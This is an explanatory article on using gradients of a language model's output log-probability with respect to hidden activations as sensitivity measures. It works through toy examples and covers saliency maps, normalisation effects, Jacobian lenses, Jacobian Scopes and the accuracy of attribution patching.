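# Gradients of Output Log-Probability with Respect to Hidden Activations as a Measure of Sensitivity

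## What is the gradient of a log-probability with respect to a hidden activation?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It computes those probabilities through many intermediate vectors of numbers, called hidden activations. The gradient of a log-probability with respect to a hidden activation measures how fast the log-probability of one chosen token would change if the numbers in that vector changed slightly. Researchers use this gradient to measure sensitivity because the longer the gradient vector is, the more a small change to the activation can shift the log-probability.

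A derivative is the rate at which a function's output changes as one of its inputs changes. A gradient is the vector of the function's derivatives with respect to several inputs.

### From text to log-probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-word prediction with the words "so long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word and "the" a probability of 0.33. In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network turns tokens into probabilities using parameters, mostly weights, that are learned in training. It uses the same weights for every text but computes new activations each time it runs.

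Most large language models are transformers. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how they work. The network looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and combines it with information about the token's position. The result is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every later layer adds its output. These layers are arranged in a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward layer, which works on one position at a time. A causal mask restricts attention to the current token and the tokens before it, because predicting the next token would be trivial if the model had access to it.

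After the last block, a layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. The resulting vector at the final position is the last hidden state. The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the last hidden state with a token's row (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) is that token's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative.

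The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. With z_v for the logit of token v, the probability is

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

and its natural logarithm is

log p(v) = z_v − log Σ_u exp(z_u).

A token's log-probability, measured in nats, is zero when the token is certain and falls without limit as the token becomes less likely. Equal changes in log-probability correspond to equal ratios between probabilities, so a drop of 0.69 nats halves a probability whatever its starting value.

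We can calculate the gradient by hand for a toy network whose last hidden state is h = (2, 1) and whose vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C.

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.727 | −0.318 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.268 | −1.318 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.050 | 0.005 | −5.318 |

### The gradient at the last hidden state

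With the text and all the weights fixed, we can replace one activation h, anywhere in the network, with other values and run the rest of the calculation. The log-probability of a target token y is then a function of the entries of h. The activation gradient g is the vector of this function's derivatives with respect to those entries, evaluated at the original value of h. Each entry of g is measured in nats per unit of activation.

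At the last hidden state, only the unembedding matrix and the softmax remain between h and the log-probability, so the gradient has an exact formula. The derivation starts with the logits. Raising z_y, the logit of y, increases the log-probability directly at rate 1, but it also increases the logarithm of the softmax's normalizing sum, which is subtracted, at rate p(y). The net rate is therefore 1 − p(y). Raising the logit of any other token v affects only the normalizing sum, so the rate is −p(v). *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof.

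The step from logits to h is simple, because each logit is the dot product of h with a fixed row w_v. The derivative of that logit with respect to h is the row itself. Multiplying each row by its logit's rate and adding up gives

g = w_y − Σ_v p(v) w_v.

The gradient is the target token's unembedding row minus the average of all the rows, weighted by the model's probabilities. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) uses the same expression with the sign reversed, because its training loss is the negative log-probability.

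In the toy network the average row is 0.727 × (1, 0) + 0.268 × (0, 1) + 0.005 × (−1, −1), or (0.723, 0.263). With A as the target token,

g = (1, 0) − (0.723, 0.263) = (0.277, −0.263).

The second entry of A's row is zero, so the second entry of h has no effect on A's logit. The gradient of A's log-probability with respect to that entry is still −0.263, because raising it makes B more probable, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, B's gain comes mostly from A. The gradient therefore depends on the row of every token in the vocabulary. It would be different for another target token, and close to zero if the model already assigned its target a probability near 1, because the average row would then almost equal w_y.

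The formula holds for the vector after the final normalisation. The gradient with respect to the residual stream just before it also depends on the derivative of the normalisation. Doubling every entry of the stream leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, so this gradient has almost no component in the direction of the stream vector itself.

### Sign, direction, norm and dot product

The sign of each entry of g shows whether a small increase in the corresponding entry of h makes A more or less likely. Here, a small increase in the first entry of h makes A more likely, and a small increase in the second makes it less likely. The full vector g points in the direction of steepest ascent, which means that of all very small steps of a given length, the step along g raises the log-probability most, and the step in the opposite direction lowers it most.

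The norm of g is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example it is √(0.277² + 0.263²) = 0.382, so a tiny step along g raises log p(A) at a rate of 0.382 nats per unit of distance. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses this norm as a saliency score and describes it as the activation's overall contribution to the log-probability. That description is too strong, because the norm measures how fast the log-probability changes in the steepest direction, not how much the current value of h contributes to the prediction. The norm also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying h by ten and dividing every unembedding row by ten would leave the toy network's predictions unchanged but reduce the norm to a tenth of its value. Comparing raw norms between two layers can therefore mislead when their activations differ in size.

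For a particular proposed change Δ, the relevant number is the dot product g · Δ. It comes from the first-order Taylor expansion, the standard way of replacing a curved function by a straight one near a point:

log p(y) at h + Δ = log p(y) at h + g · Δ + remainder.

For small steps, the remainder shrinks with the square of the length of Δ, so it soon becomes negligible compared with the dot product. Dropping it leaves the first-order prediction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) justifies using gradients as sensitivity measures with the same expansion, applied to the network's input.

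A long step Δ can have a small dot product with the gradient g. The dot product g · Δ is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it equals that product only when they point in the same direction. In the toy network, the step (0.688, 0.726) has length 1 and is perpendicular to the gradient, so the first-order prediction is no change in log p(A). The true change is only −0.006 because the step raises the logits of A and B by nearly the same amount.

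### A test, and the reason for the gap

If we add 1 to only the second entry of h, the step is Δ = (0, 1) and the first-order prediction for the change in A's log-probability is −0.263. At the new activation, h = (2, 2), the logits are 2, 2 and −4. The probability of A falls from 0.727 to 0.499, and its log-probability falls from −0.318 to −0.694. The actual change is therefore −0.376, about 43% larger in magnitude than the prediction.

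The gradient is computed correctly, but the first-order prediction is inaccurate because it assumes the slope stays constant over the whole step. The slope of log p(A) with respect to the second entry is p(C) − p(B), which is −0.263 at the start. As the second entry rises, B becomes more likely, and the slope steepens to −0.498 by the end of the step.

Mathematicians call this change of slope curvature, and here it too has a simple form. The second derivative in the second entry is minus the variance of the rows' second entries (0, 1 and −1), with the token probabilities as weights. That comes to −0.204. Half of this number times the squared step, or −0.102, accounts for most of the missing −0.113. Because the correction grows with the square of the step while the prediction grows only in proportion to it, smaller steps fare much better:

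| Added to second entry | Predicted change | Actual change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2627 | −0.3762 | −0.1135 |
| 0.5 | −0.1314 | −0.1584 | −0.0271 |
| 0.1 | −0.0263 | −0.0273 | −0.0010 |

Halving the step cuts the gap to about a quarter, and a tenth of the step leaves about a hundredth of it.

At the last hidden state, the second derivative of the log-probability in any direction is minus a variance, so it is never positive. The true curve therefore never rises above the straight line that the gradient describes, so first-order predictions overstate gains and understate losses. For a step of length 1 along g, the predicted increase in log p(A) is 0.382, but the actual increase is 0.230. For earlier activations, the error can have either sign, because the layers between them and the output can bend the function upward or downward.

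### One backward pass for every layer and position

The chain rule gives the gradient at those earlier activations, though the formula is longer than w_y minus an average. Suppose one vector in the network determines the next. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each entry of the later vector with respect to each entry of the earlier one. The gradient at the earlier vector is the transpose of the Jacobian (the same table with rows and columns swapped) times the gradient at the later vector. The output's sensitivity to an earlier entry is therefore a sum over the later entries it affects. Each term is how strongly the earlier entry affects a later one, times how strongly that later one affects the output.

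Suppose the toy network has an earlier layer that takes the residual stream k = (2, 0) and adds half of the first entry to the second, which produces h = (2, 1) as before. The second entry of k affects only the second entry of h, so its gradient is still −0.263. The first entry of k affects both entries of h. It passes directly into the first, where the gradient is 0.277, and half of it is added to the second, where the gradient is −0.263. Its gradient is therefore 0.277 − 0.131 = 0.146. Every transformer block has this direct path, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The gradient at a layer's input is therefore the gradient at its output plus a term from the layer's own computation.

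Software computes these gradients using reverse-mode automatic differentiation. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes the method in two phases. The forward phase computes the output, stores the intermediate values and records which values depend on which. The backward phase works from the chosen output towards the inputs, computing the derivative of the output with respect to each intermediate value. *A Step-by-step Introduction to the Implementation of Automatic Differentiation* (2024) contrasts this with forward mode, which computes the derivatives of all variables with respect to a single input. Reverse mode suits activation gradients because there is one output, the log-probability of y, and many intermediate values.

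The reverse mode takes far less computation than nudging each activation separately. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each residual vector has about 131 million numbers in its residual streams between the layers. Nudging them one at a time would take about 131 million full or partial runs of the network. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) estimates that a full gradient by the reverse mode often takes only about four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function once. However, the reverse mode needs more memory, because the stored values must stay available until the backward run has used them.

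A single backward pass gives the gradient at every token position. An activation at an earlier token can affect the prediction only through attention layers above it, and the backward pass follows those connections in reverse. No attention remains after the last block, so the gradient there is exactly zero at every position except the one making the prediction. The causal mask makes the gradient zero at every depth for tokens after that position.

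This is the same method, backpropagation, that trains neural networks. Training uses it to compute how the output depends on the weights, and then changes them. An activation gradient treats the weights as constants. *Attribution Patching*, Nanda's post on finding the components behind a model's behaviour, explicitly assumes that the output is locally a linear function of the activations with the parameters fixed, and computes the gradient with respect to each activation in a single backward pass.

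Some researchers have also used such gradients to change the activations. Ulmer (2019), in *Recoding latent sentence representations*, did this with recurrent networks, an older architecture that carries one hidden state from word to word. After each word, his mechanism computed an error score, which in one variant was based on the probability of the actual next word. It then moved the hidden state a small step against the gradient of that score, leaving the weights unchanged, before the network continued. The gains over an ordinary recurrent network were minor, and the step size was one of the main practical difficulties.

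### Sensitivity without a backward pass

Computing the gradient at the last hidden state doesn't require a backward pass, because the forward pass already produces the probabilities in the formula. Several recent papers use this shortcut.

*Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this gradient to reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a problem several times and a checking program rewards the correct attempts. The method computes w_y minus the average row for each token, then averages these vectors over the attempt. It also allows for a temperature T, which divides both the logits before the softmax and the gradient. A correct attempt earns a larger reward when its vector points away from those of other correct attempts. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 7.5% on a single try after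 this training, against 4.6% with the standard method. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Xia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same vectors but gives more weight to tokens whose hidden state resembles those the model produces on reasoning tasks. On the MATH500 problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 68.5% with this weighting and 67.0% without it.

These results are good evidence that the vectors help distinguish attempts during training. Neither method changes a hidden activation and compares the outcome with the prediction, so the results do not show how accurately the vectors predict the effect of such a change.

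In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used a bolder shortcut to find which training document lay behind a model's answer. They started by asking whether, to first order, pushing the hidden states towards a document's activations would make the answer more likely. They wrote down the exact gradient at the last layer, then dropped the average row and kept only w_y for each token of the answer. Each document's score was the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors align) between the sum of those rows and the document's average activation. Combined with an ordinary text-similarity search, the method placed a correct source in its top ten in 42.3% of cases on average, up from 37.3% for the strongest search method alone.

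The improvement came from the combination, and the shortcut alone can discard a lot. In the toy network, dropping the average row changes the gradient for A from (0.277, −0.263) to (1, 0), which is more than twice as long and points about 43 degrees away. The shortened gradient predicts that adding 1 to the second entry of h has no effect, but this change lowers log p(A) by 0.376. The missing term also does not cancel when ranking documents for the same answer, because its dot product with the activation differs between documents. The retrieval figures suggest that the shortcut may still rank documents usefully, but it measures agreement with the answer's tokens and leaves out competition from all other tokens.

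## How does it differ from the gradient with respect to the input?

The input gradient is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the network's input. In a language model, the input is the token embeddings, so each token has its own gradient vector. The activation gradient is the derivative with respect to a vector partway through the network. The chain rule relates the two gradients exactly, but they measure sensitivity to changes in different vectors, and their sizes are not directly comparable.

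### Saliency maps for images and words

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of an image classifier's score for one class with respect to every pixel. They started from a linear classifier, where each pixel has a fixed weight and a larger weight means the pixel matters more. Near a given image, a deep network can be approximated by a linear function, its first-order Taylor expansion, whose weights are the gradient. The pixels with the largest derivatives need to change least to affect the score most. A colour pixel has three derivatives, and they kept the largest in absolute value. They called the resulting picture a saliency map.

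To check that the maps located objects, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in images from a 2013 competition. Their network had not been trained on object locations, and their method failed on 46.4% of the test images when allowed five guesses per image. The winning system, which had been trained on object locations, failed on 29.9%. They also discussed gradients with respect to the inputs of intermediate layers, which are activation gradients.

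Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the method to word embeddings in three small sentiment classifiers. For "I hate the movie", all three had their largest derivatives at "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had large derivatives only in the second clause, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. It confidently classified the second clause alone as positive, so the first clause must have decided the result despite its small derivatives. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) attributes this weakness in the method to the assumption that the score is a linear combination of the input features.

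A word's gradient has as many entries as its embedding, so researchers must choose how to reduce it to a single score. Liu and Chu use the gradient's norm, while earlier work they cite adds up the absolute values of its entries. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) uses the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which can be negative, or zero even when the gradient is large. These choices affect how words are ranked. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

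### The chain rule connects the two gradients

Call the embedding of token t x_t, and the activation gradient at position s of some layer g_s. Let J_{s,t} be the Jacobian of the activation at position s with respect to x_t. Then

input gradient at x_t = Σ_{s ≥ t} J_{s,t}ᵀ g_s.

The sum starts at position t because the causal mask prevents a token from affecting earlier positions. It has to include all later positions because attention may already have copied information about the token to any of them.

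A two-token version of the toy network shows what happens if we leave some out. Let the embeddings be x₁ = (0, 2) and x₂ = (2, 0). The first and second layers each add a quarter of the vector at position 1 to the vector at position 2. Position 1 stays at (0, 2), while position 2 goes from (2, 0) to (2, 0.5) to (2, 1), the same h as before.

The first token affects h by two routes, because the copying can happen in either layer. Each route contributes a quarter of the gradient at h, which is (0.277, −0.263), so the first token's input gradient is half of that, or (0.139, −0.131). A calculation that followed only the route through position 2 between the layers would give (0.069, −0.066), half the correct value.

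The formula also requires the vectors to carry all the information that passes through that depth. The residual streams at all positions together meet this condition, but the output of a single attention layer does not, because the residual stream also carries information around that layer.

At the embedding layer, the activation is the input. Each activation's Jacobian with respect to the input embeddings is the identity matrix at its own position and zero elsewhere, so the two gradients are equal. After the last block, only the final position's term is needed to compute the input gradient with the chain rule.

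### Words and internal directions

The input gradient shows which words in a particular text the prediction is sensitive to, taking every layer into account. The activation gradient shows which directions of change in the activation at a chosen layer affect the prediction most, and it accounts only for the layers after that one. It therefore does not show how the text produced the activation, or whether any text could move it in the direction of steepest ascent.

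An advantage of internal directions is that researchers can compare them across prompts. The seventh word of one prompt has no natural counterpart in another, but the residual stream at layer 20 has the same coordinates for every text. A researcher can take one direction v, such as the difference between a model's average activations on French and English text, and compute g · v for thousands of prompts. Each result is the rate at which the target's log-probability would change as the researcher adds v to the activation.

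The Jacobian lens goes further by averaging the derivatives themselves. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It averages the Jacobian from a middle layer's residual stream to the final residual stream over many prompts and positions. Multiplying the transpose of this average by a token's unembedding row gives one direction for that token. This direction resembles an average activation gradient, but for the token's logit rather than its log-probability, and without the final normalisation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) interprets other directions by ranking tokens according to the inner product of their lens directions with the direction being interpreted.

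Such an average may not describe any single prompt. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that averaging favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, stay steady over later token positions and are consistent between contexts. In four open models, the lens directions scored higher than random directions on all three properties. A direction that strongly raises a token's logit in one context and lowers it equally in another would have large gradients in both but cancel out of the average.

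### A large activation gradient with a small input gradient

An activation can have a large gradient even when the input tokens that feed into it have small ones. Suppose each layer of the two-token network copied a hundredth of the first token's vector instead of a quarter, and we changed x₂ to (2, 0.96) so that h remained (2, 1). The gradient at h would still have norm 0.382, but the first token's input gradient would have norm only 0.008, because a small change to that token would barely move h.

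Contributions can also cancel. In the earlier one-token example, the effects of k's first entry through the two entries of h partly cancelled, leaving a gradient of 0.146. If the layer had added 1.056 times the first entry instead of half of it, while h stayed the same, the two effects would have cancelled almost exactly, even though both entries of h would still have had sizeable gradients.

The gradient can be small at a hidden activation but large at the input. This happens when lower layers amplify a change to the input, or when most of a word's influence reaches the output without passing through that activation.

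### Why neither gradient describes a word swap

Both gradients describe the effect of very small changes, whereas replacing a word moves its embedding a long way. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, points out that real inputs occupy only discrete points in the embedding space. Most points near a word's embedding correspond to no word.

In the two-token network with quarter copying, suppose we replace the first token with one whose embedding is (2, 0). The embedding changes by (2, −2), and the dot product of this change with the input gradient gives a predicted rise in log p(A) of 0.540. But log p(A) starts at −0.318 and cannot go above zero, so it can rise by at most 0.318. At the new activation, h = (3, 0), the probability of A is 0.950 and the true increase in log p(A) is 0.267.

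The activation gradient gives the same wrong prediction here, since h moves by (1, −1) and g · (1, −1) is also 0.540. The two predictions agree only because the toy layers are linear. In a real network, we could run the new text, record how far the activations moved and multiply those movements by the activation gradients. That would remove the error from approximating the lower layers, but not the upper ones. We would also have to do this at every position from the changed word onwards, and if the replacement split into a different number of tokens, there would be no obvious way to match the positions.

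### Comparing norms at different depths

The size of the activations affects the gradient's norm most clearly just before the final normalisation. Let f(r) be the target's log-probability as a function of the residual stream r at that point, and suppose that the normalisation removes scale completely. Then, for every positive number c,

f(c·r) = f(r).

Differentiating both sides with respect to c, at c = 1, gives g · r = 0, so the gradient is orthogonal to the activation. Differentiating with respect to r gives c·g(c·r) = g(r), so multiplying the activation by c divides its gradient by c. For a fixed direction of r, the gradient's norm is therefore inversely proportional to the norm of r.

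Many recent models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries without first subtracting the mean. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives its Jacobian for a vector x with C entries and normalised output y:

∂y_i/∂x_j = (√C / ‖x‖) × (δ_ij − y_i y_j / C),

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The first factor shrinks the gradient as x grows, and the second removes its component along x.

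We can add an RMSNorm to the toy network, with a gain of 1.581 on both entries so that its output is again h = (2, 1). Each of the following residual streams then produces the same h and the same probabilities:

| Residual stream r | Norm of r | Gradient at r | Norm of gradient | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.236 | (0.161, −0.321) | 0.359 | 0.803 |
| (4, 2) | 4.472 | (0.080, −0.161) | 0.180 | 0.803 |
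| (20, 10) | 22.361 | (0.016, −0.032) | 0.036 | 0.803 |

At earlier layers the relation is only approximate. If we double the residual stream in the middle of a network, the later layers still add outputs of roughly the same size as before, so they make up a smaller share of the total. *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (2026), which studies the scale of weight matrices, lists three things that break exact scale invariance: residual connections, attention scaling, and the small constant that RMSNorm adds to avoid dividing by zero.

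Scale still matters at those layers, because each attention or feedforward layer normalises its input first. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that a larger activation lowers the maximum factor by which this normalisation can scale the gradient passing back through it. This also affects comparisons between tokens within one layer, because some tokens have "massive activations", with a few entries far larger than the rest. The gradients at these tokens can be small even if a 1% change in the activation would affect the output as much as it does at other tokens.

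Raw gradient norms at different depths are not directly comparable, because residual streams usually grow as layers add to them. A tenfold growth could by itself make the gradient ten times smaller. This makes any trend across layers harder to interpret, including those in studies of reworded prompts.

One remedy is to multiply the gradient's norm by the activation's norm. The product is the rate of change in nats per unit of relative change in the activation, so in the table above, a step 1% as long as r can shift log p(A) by at most about 0.008. The dot product g · h is less suitable for comparing layers. Making h 1% longer changes the log-probability by about g · h / 100, but in the toy network g · h is 0.292 after the normalisation and zero just before it.

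Both quantities depend on where the zero point of the activation lies. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed this at the input in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, using two handwritten-digit classifiers. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, with the first layer's biases adjusted to compensate. Their predictions and gradients were identical, but multiplying the gradients by the inputs gave different saliency maps. Activations at a hidden layer can be shifted in the same way.

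A measure that accounts for how much an activation typically varies avoids this problem. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation over a set of texts, then √(gᵀΣg) is the standard deviation of the first-order prediction as the activation varies around its mean. Shifting, stretching or rotating the coordinates doesn't change this value, provided the later weights compensate. The value does depend on which texts are in the set, and it is still a first-order estimate.

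### A Jacobian that reproduces the output

Multiplying an ordinary Jacobian by the input does not generally reproduce a network's output. For example, the Jacobian of the toy network's normalisation times r is exactly zero, although the normalisation's output is (2, 1).

Golden altered the gradient calculation so that the product does match. For a given text, he held constant the divisor in each normalisation, the attention weights and the gating part of each activation function, which left only a linear path from the input. The resulting "detached Jacobian" has one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

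The matrices also contain recognisable content. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit".

Despite the exact match, the detached Jacobian does not measure sensitivity. In the toy network with r = (4, 2), freezing the divisor gives h = 0.5 × r, which is correct at that point but implies that doubling r would double h, when h would not change. Golden likewise notes that in full models the mapping is accurate only at the input for which he computed it. The detached Jacobian breaks an output into contributions from the tokens, whereas an ordinary gradient describes how a small change would affect the output.

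### Tracing a prediction to words with Jacobian Scopes

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly each input token affects the last hidden state along a chosen vector v, which represents some feature of the prediction. Token t's influence is the norm of vᵀJ_t, where J_t is the Jacobian of the last hidden state with respect to that token's embedding. This norm is the largest first-order change along v that a unit-length perturbation of the embedding could cause. Computing the full Jacobian would take one backward pass for every entry of the hidden state, but computing vᵀJ_t for all tokens takes only one pass. On one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069.

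Semantic Scope sets v to the target token's unembedding row, so it measures the sensitivity of that token's logit and leaves out competition from other tokens. In one example, a small LLaMA model completed a description of a person's politics. The influence on "liberal" came mainly from the word "Columbia", and the influence on "conservative" came mainly from "the South". In a short detective story, the method linked each suspect to the relevant clue. The scores in these examples are easy to interpret, but such plausible patterns could also arise by chance or from the selection of examples.

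The Temperature Scope sets v to the direction of the last hidden state to find which tokens affect that vector's length. The length multiplies all the logits, so a longer vector gives a more concentrated distribution. Liu and colleagues apply this to sequences of two-digit numbers, where the predicted probabilities form a roughly bell-shaped curve whose variance is inversely proportional to the length. The influential tokens were in earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one when the model continued a chaotic series, but mostly near the end when it continued a random walk.

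The final normalisation limits what this variant can detect. In the toy network with equal gains, the last hidden state always has length 2.236, so every token would have a Temperature score of zero. In a model that uses RMSNorm, the length can vary appreciably only because the learned gains differ between entries. A third variant, the Fisher Scope, uses the direction that most affects the whole distribution.

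Liu and colleagues also tested the rankings by replacing the embeddings of the 5%, 10% and 20% most influential tokens with zeros and measuring the fall in the correct token's log-probability. They did this on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. The table gives their combined scores for two models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. A more negative score is better. Input × Gradient multiplies each embedding by its gradient, entry by entry, and takes the norm of the result.

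| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Input × Gradient | −1.28 | −1.39 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 |

All the gradient methods did far better than chance, which is good evidence that local derivatives help find words that matter. But across six models and two datasets, the Semantic Scope beat Input × Gradient in only half of the twelve comparisons. The best of the three Scopes significantly beat the best older method in ten of the twelve, but Liu and colleagues picked the best methods using the same results they then tested, and they had more Scopes than older methods to choose from.

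The type of intervention also mattered. Using padding tokens instead of zeros shrank the Semantic Scope's score for Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA from −1.64 to −0.80, level with Input × Gradient. Neither zeros nor padding tokens resemble an ordinary change of wording.

Because the method goes directly from the last hidden state to the input, it does not identify which layers or internal directions carry a word's influence. It can also give high scores to early tokens that serve as attention sinks, which attract attention almost regardless of their content. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the early numbers' influence in the random-walk example to this effect.

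## How well does it predict the effect of changing an activation?

The direct test of an activation gradient is to change the activation, run the rest of the network, and compare the change in log-probability with the first-order prediction. The prediction tends to be accurate when the change is small relative to the rest of the residual stream, and poor when the change replaces most of the stream. Even when predictions are the wrong size, they can still rank activations in roughly the right order.

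Researchers change activations in two ways. In activation patching, they replace an activation with its value from another run of the same network. In perturbation tests, they add a vector whose length and direction they choose, often at random.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one detail. In an example from Nanda, for a task called indirect object identification, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the corrupted prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the clean run, and measures how far the output moves towards "Mary". Each activation tested this way needs its own forward pass.

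Attribution patching estimates all these effects together:

1. Run the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
3. Do one backward pass on the corrupted run, which gives the gradient of the output score with respect to every activation.
4. For each activation, subtract the corrupted value from the clean value, multiply the result by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

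The fourth step is to compute the dot product g · Δ, where Δ is the difference in the activation between the two runs. Nanda's output score is the logit difference between the two names, but the steps are the same for a log-probability.

Attribution patching takes far less computation because the fourth step needs no further runs of the model. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, each with 25 attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer). For a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which is about as much computation as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much as a forward pass. Nanda puts the speed-up at 30,000 times but concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions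 together and then look more closely only at the heads that matter.

In the toy network, suppose the corrupted run gives h = (2, 1) and the clean run gives h = (1, 2). Two attention heads and a feedforward layer add their outputs to h, and together they account for the whole difference in h between the runs. The table shows the effect on log p(A) of replacing each output separately and of replacing all of h.

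| Activation replaced | Change in h | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (−0.1, 0) | −0.0277 | −0.0288 |
| Head 2 | (0, 0.2) | −0.0525 | −0.0567 |
| Feedforward layer | (−0.9, 0.8) | −0.4599 | −0.7911 |
| All of h | (−1, 1) | −0.5401 | −1.0000 |

The predictions for the two heads are within 8% of the actual effects, but the prediction for all of h is only slightly more than half the actual effect. The first three predictions add up to the fourth because the estimates are linear. The first three actual effects add up to only −0.8766, because each replacement changes the token probabilities that the effects of the others depend on.

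The error also depends on which run supplies the gradient. If we start from h = (1, 2) and patch in (2, 1), log p(A) rises by exactly 1, but the gradient at (1, 2) predicts a rise of 1.460. So for the same pair of runs, the gradient overestimates the effect of this patch but underestimates the effect of the reverse patch.

### Why head outputs are easier to predict than the residual stream

Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The approximation was close for the outputs of attention heads, the quantities computed inside them, and the outputs of nearly all whole layers. It was poor for the residual stream and the output of the first feedforward layer.

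Nanda's explanation is the relative size of the change. Every layer normalises the residual stream before using it, so what matters is how large a change is compared with the rest of the stream. One head contributes a small share of the total, whereas patching the stream at a position replaces everything there. The first feedforward layer's output is also a large share, because the stream holds little else at that point. In GPT-2 Small, later layers also seem to use that output much as they would use the token embedding. Its values therefore correspond to separate tokens, and there is little reason to expect the network to behave smoothly between them.

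Nanda had expected patches to the residual stream near the last layer to work almost perfectly, because so little computation remains after them. The final normalisation prevents this. Just before it, the gradient g is orthogonal to the stream r, so the predicted effect of replacing r with another stream r′ is

g · (r′ − r) = g · r′.

This prediction is proportional to the length of the replacement r′, but the actual effect doesn't depend on that length because the normalisation removes it. In the toy network with an RMSNorm and r = (4, 2), replacing r with either (2, 4) or (8, 16) gives h = (1, 2) and lowers log p(A) by 1. The predicted changes are −0.482 for (2, 4) and −1.927 for (8, 16).

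Some errors occur because components react to each other. GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which compensate when another head stops working. Their responses can be strongly nonlinear while an activation is gradually replaced, yet cancel out over the full replacement. A linear prediction may then rate a head as important even though patching it barely changes the output. Nanda considers these false positives less harmful than missed components, because a researcher can check the highest-scoring activations with real patches, and a missed component would not be among them.

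Activation patching itself fails when the output changes only if two activations change together. Patching either one alone has no effect, so a correct gradient-based prediction for a single patch would also be zero, and both methods would miss the joint effect.

### Measured errors in larger tests

Nanda's comparison covered one small model and one task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared predicted and actual effects on the log-probability of the correct token for fourteen model-task pairs, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each pair, they averaged the absolute prediction errors for the five components with the largest actual effects, then divided that average by the range of the actual effects.

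| Task | Pairings | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5 | 14.8% (Qwen2.5 1.5B) | 22.3% (Pythia 410M) |
| Continuing with a larger number | 4 | 7.4% (Gemma 2 2B) | 44.1% (GPT-2) |
| Recalling a fact | 5 | 41.6% (Qwen2.5 1.5B) | 68.7% (Pythia 410M) |

Larger models were not consistently easier to predict. On factual recall, the error was 51.7% for Gemma 2 2B and 60.8% for Gemma 2 9B. The differences between tasks are harder to interpret because Zhang and Wang swapped names in the first task but inserted a random token into the prompt in the other two. Inserting a random token may change the activations more than swapping names does.

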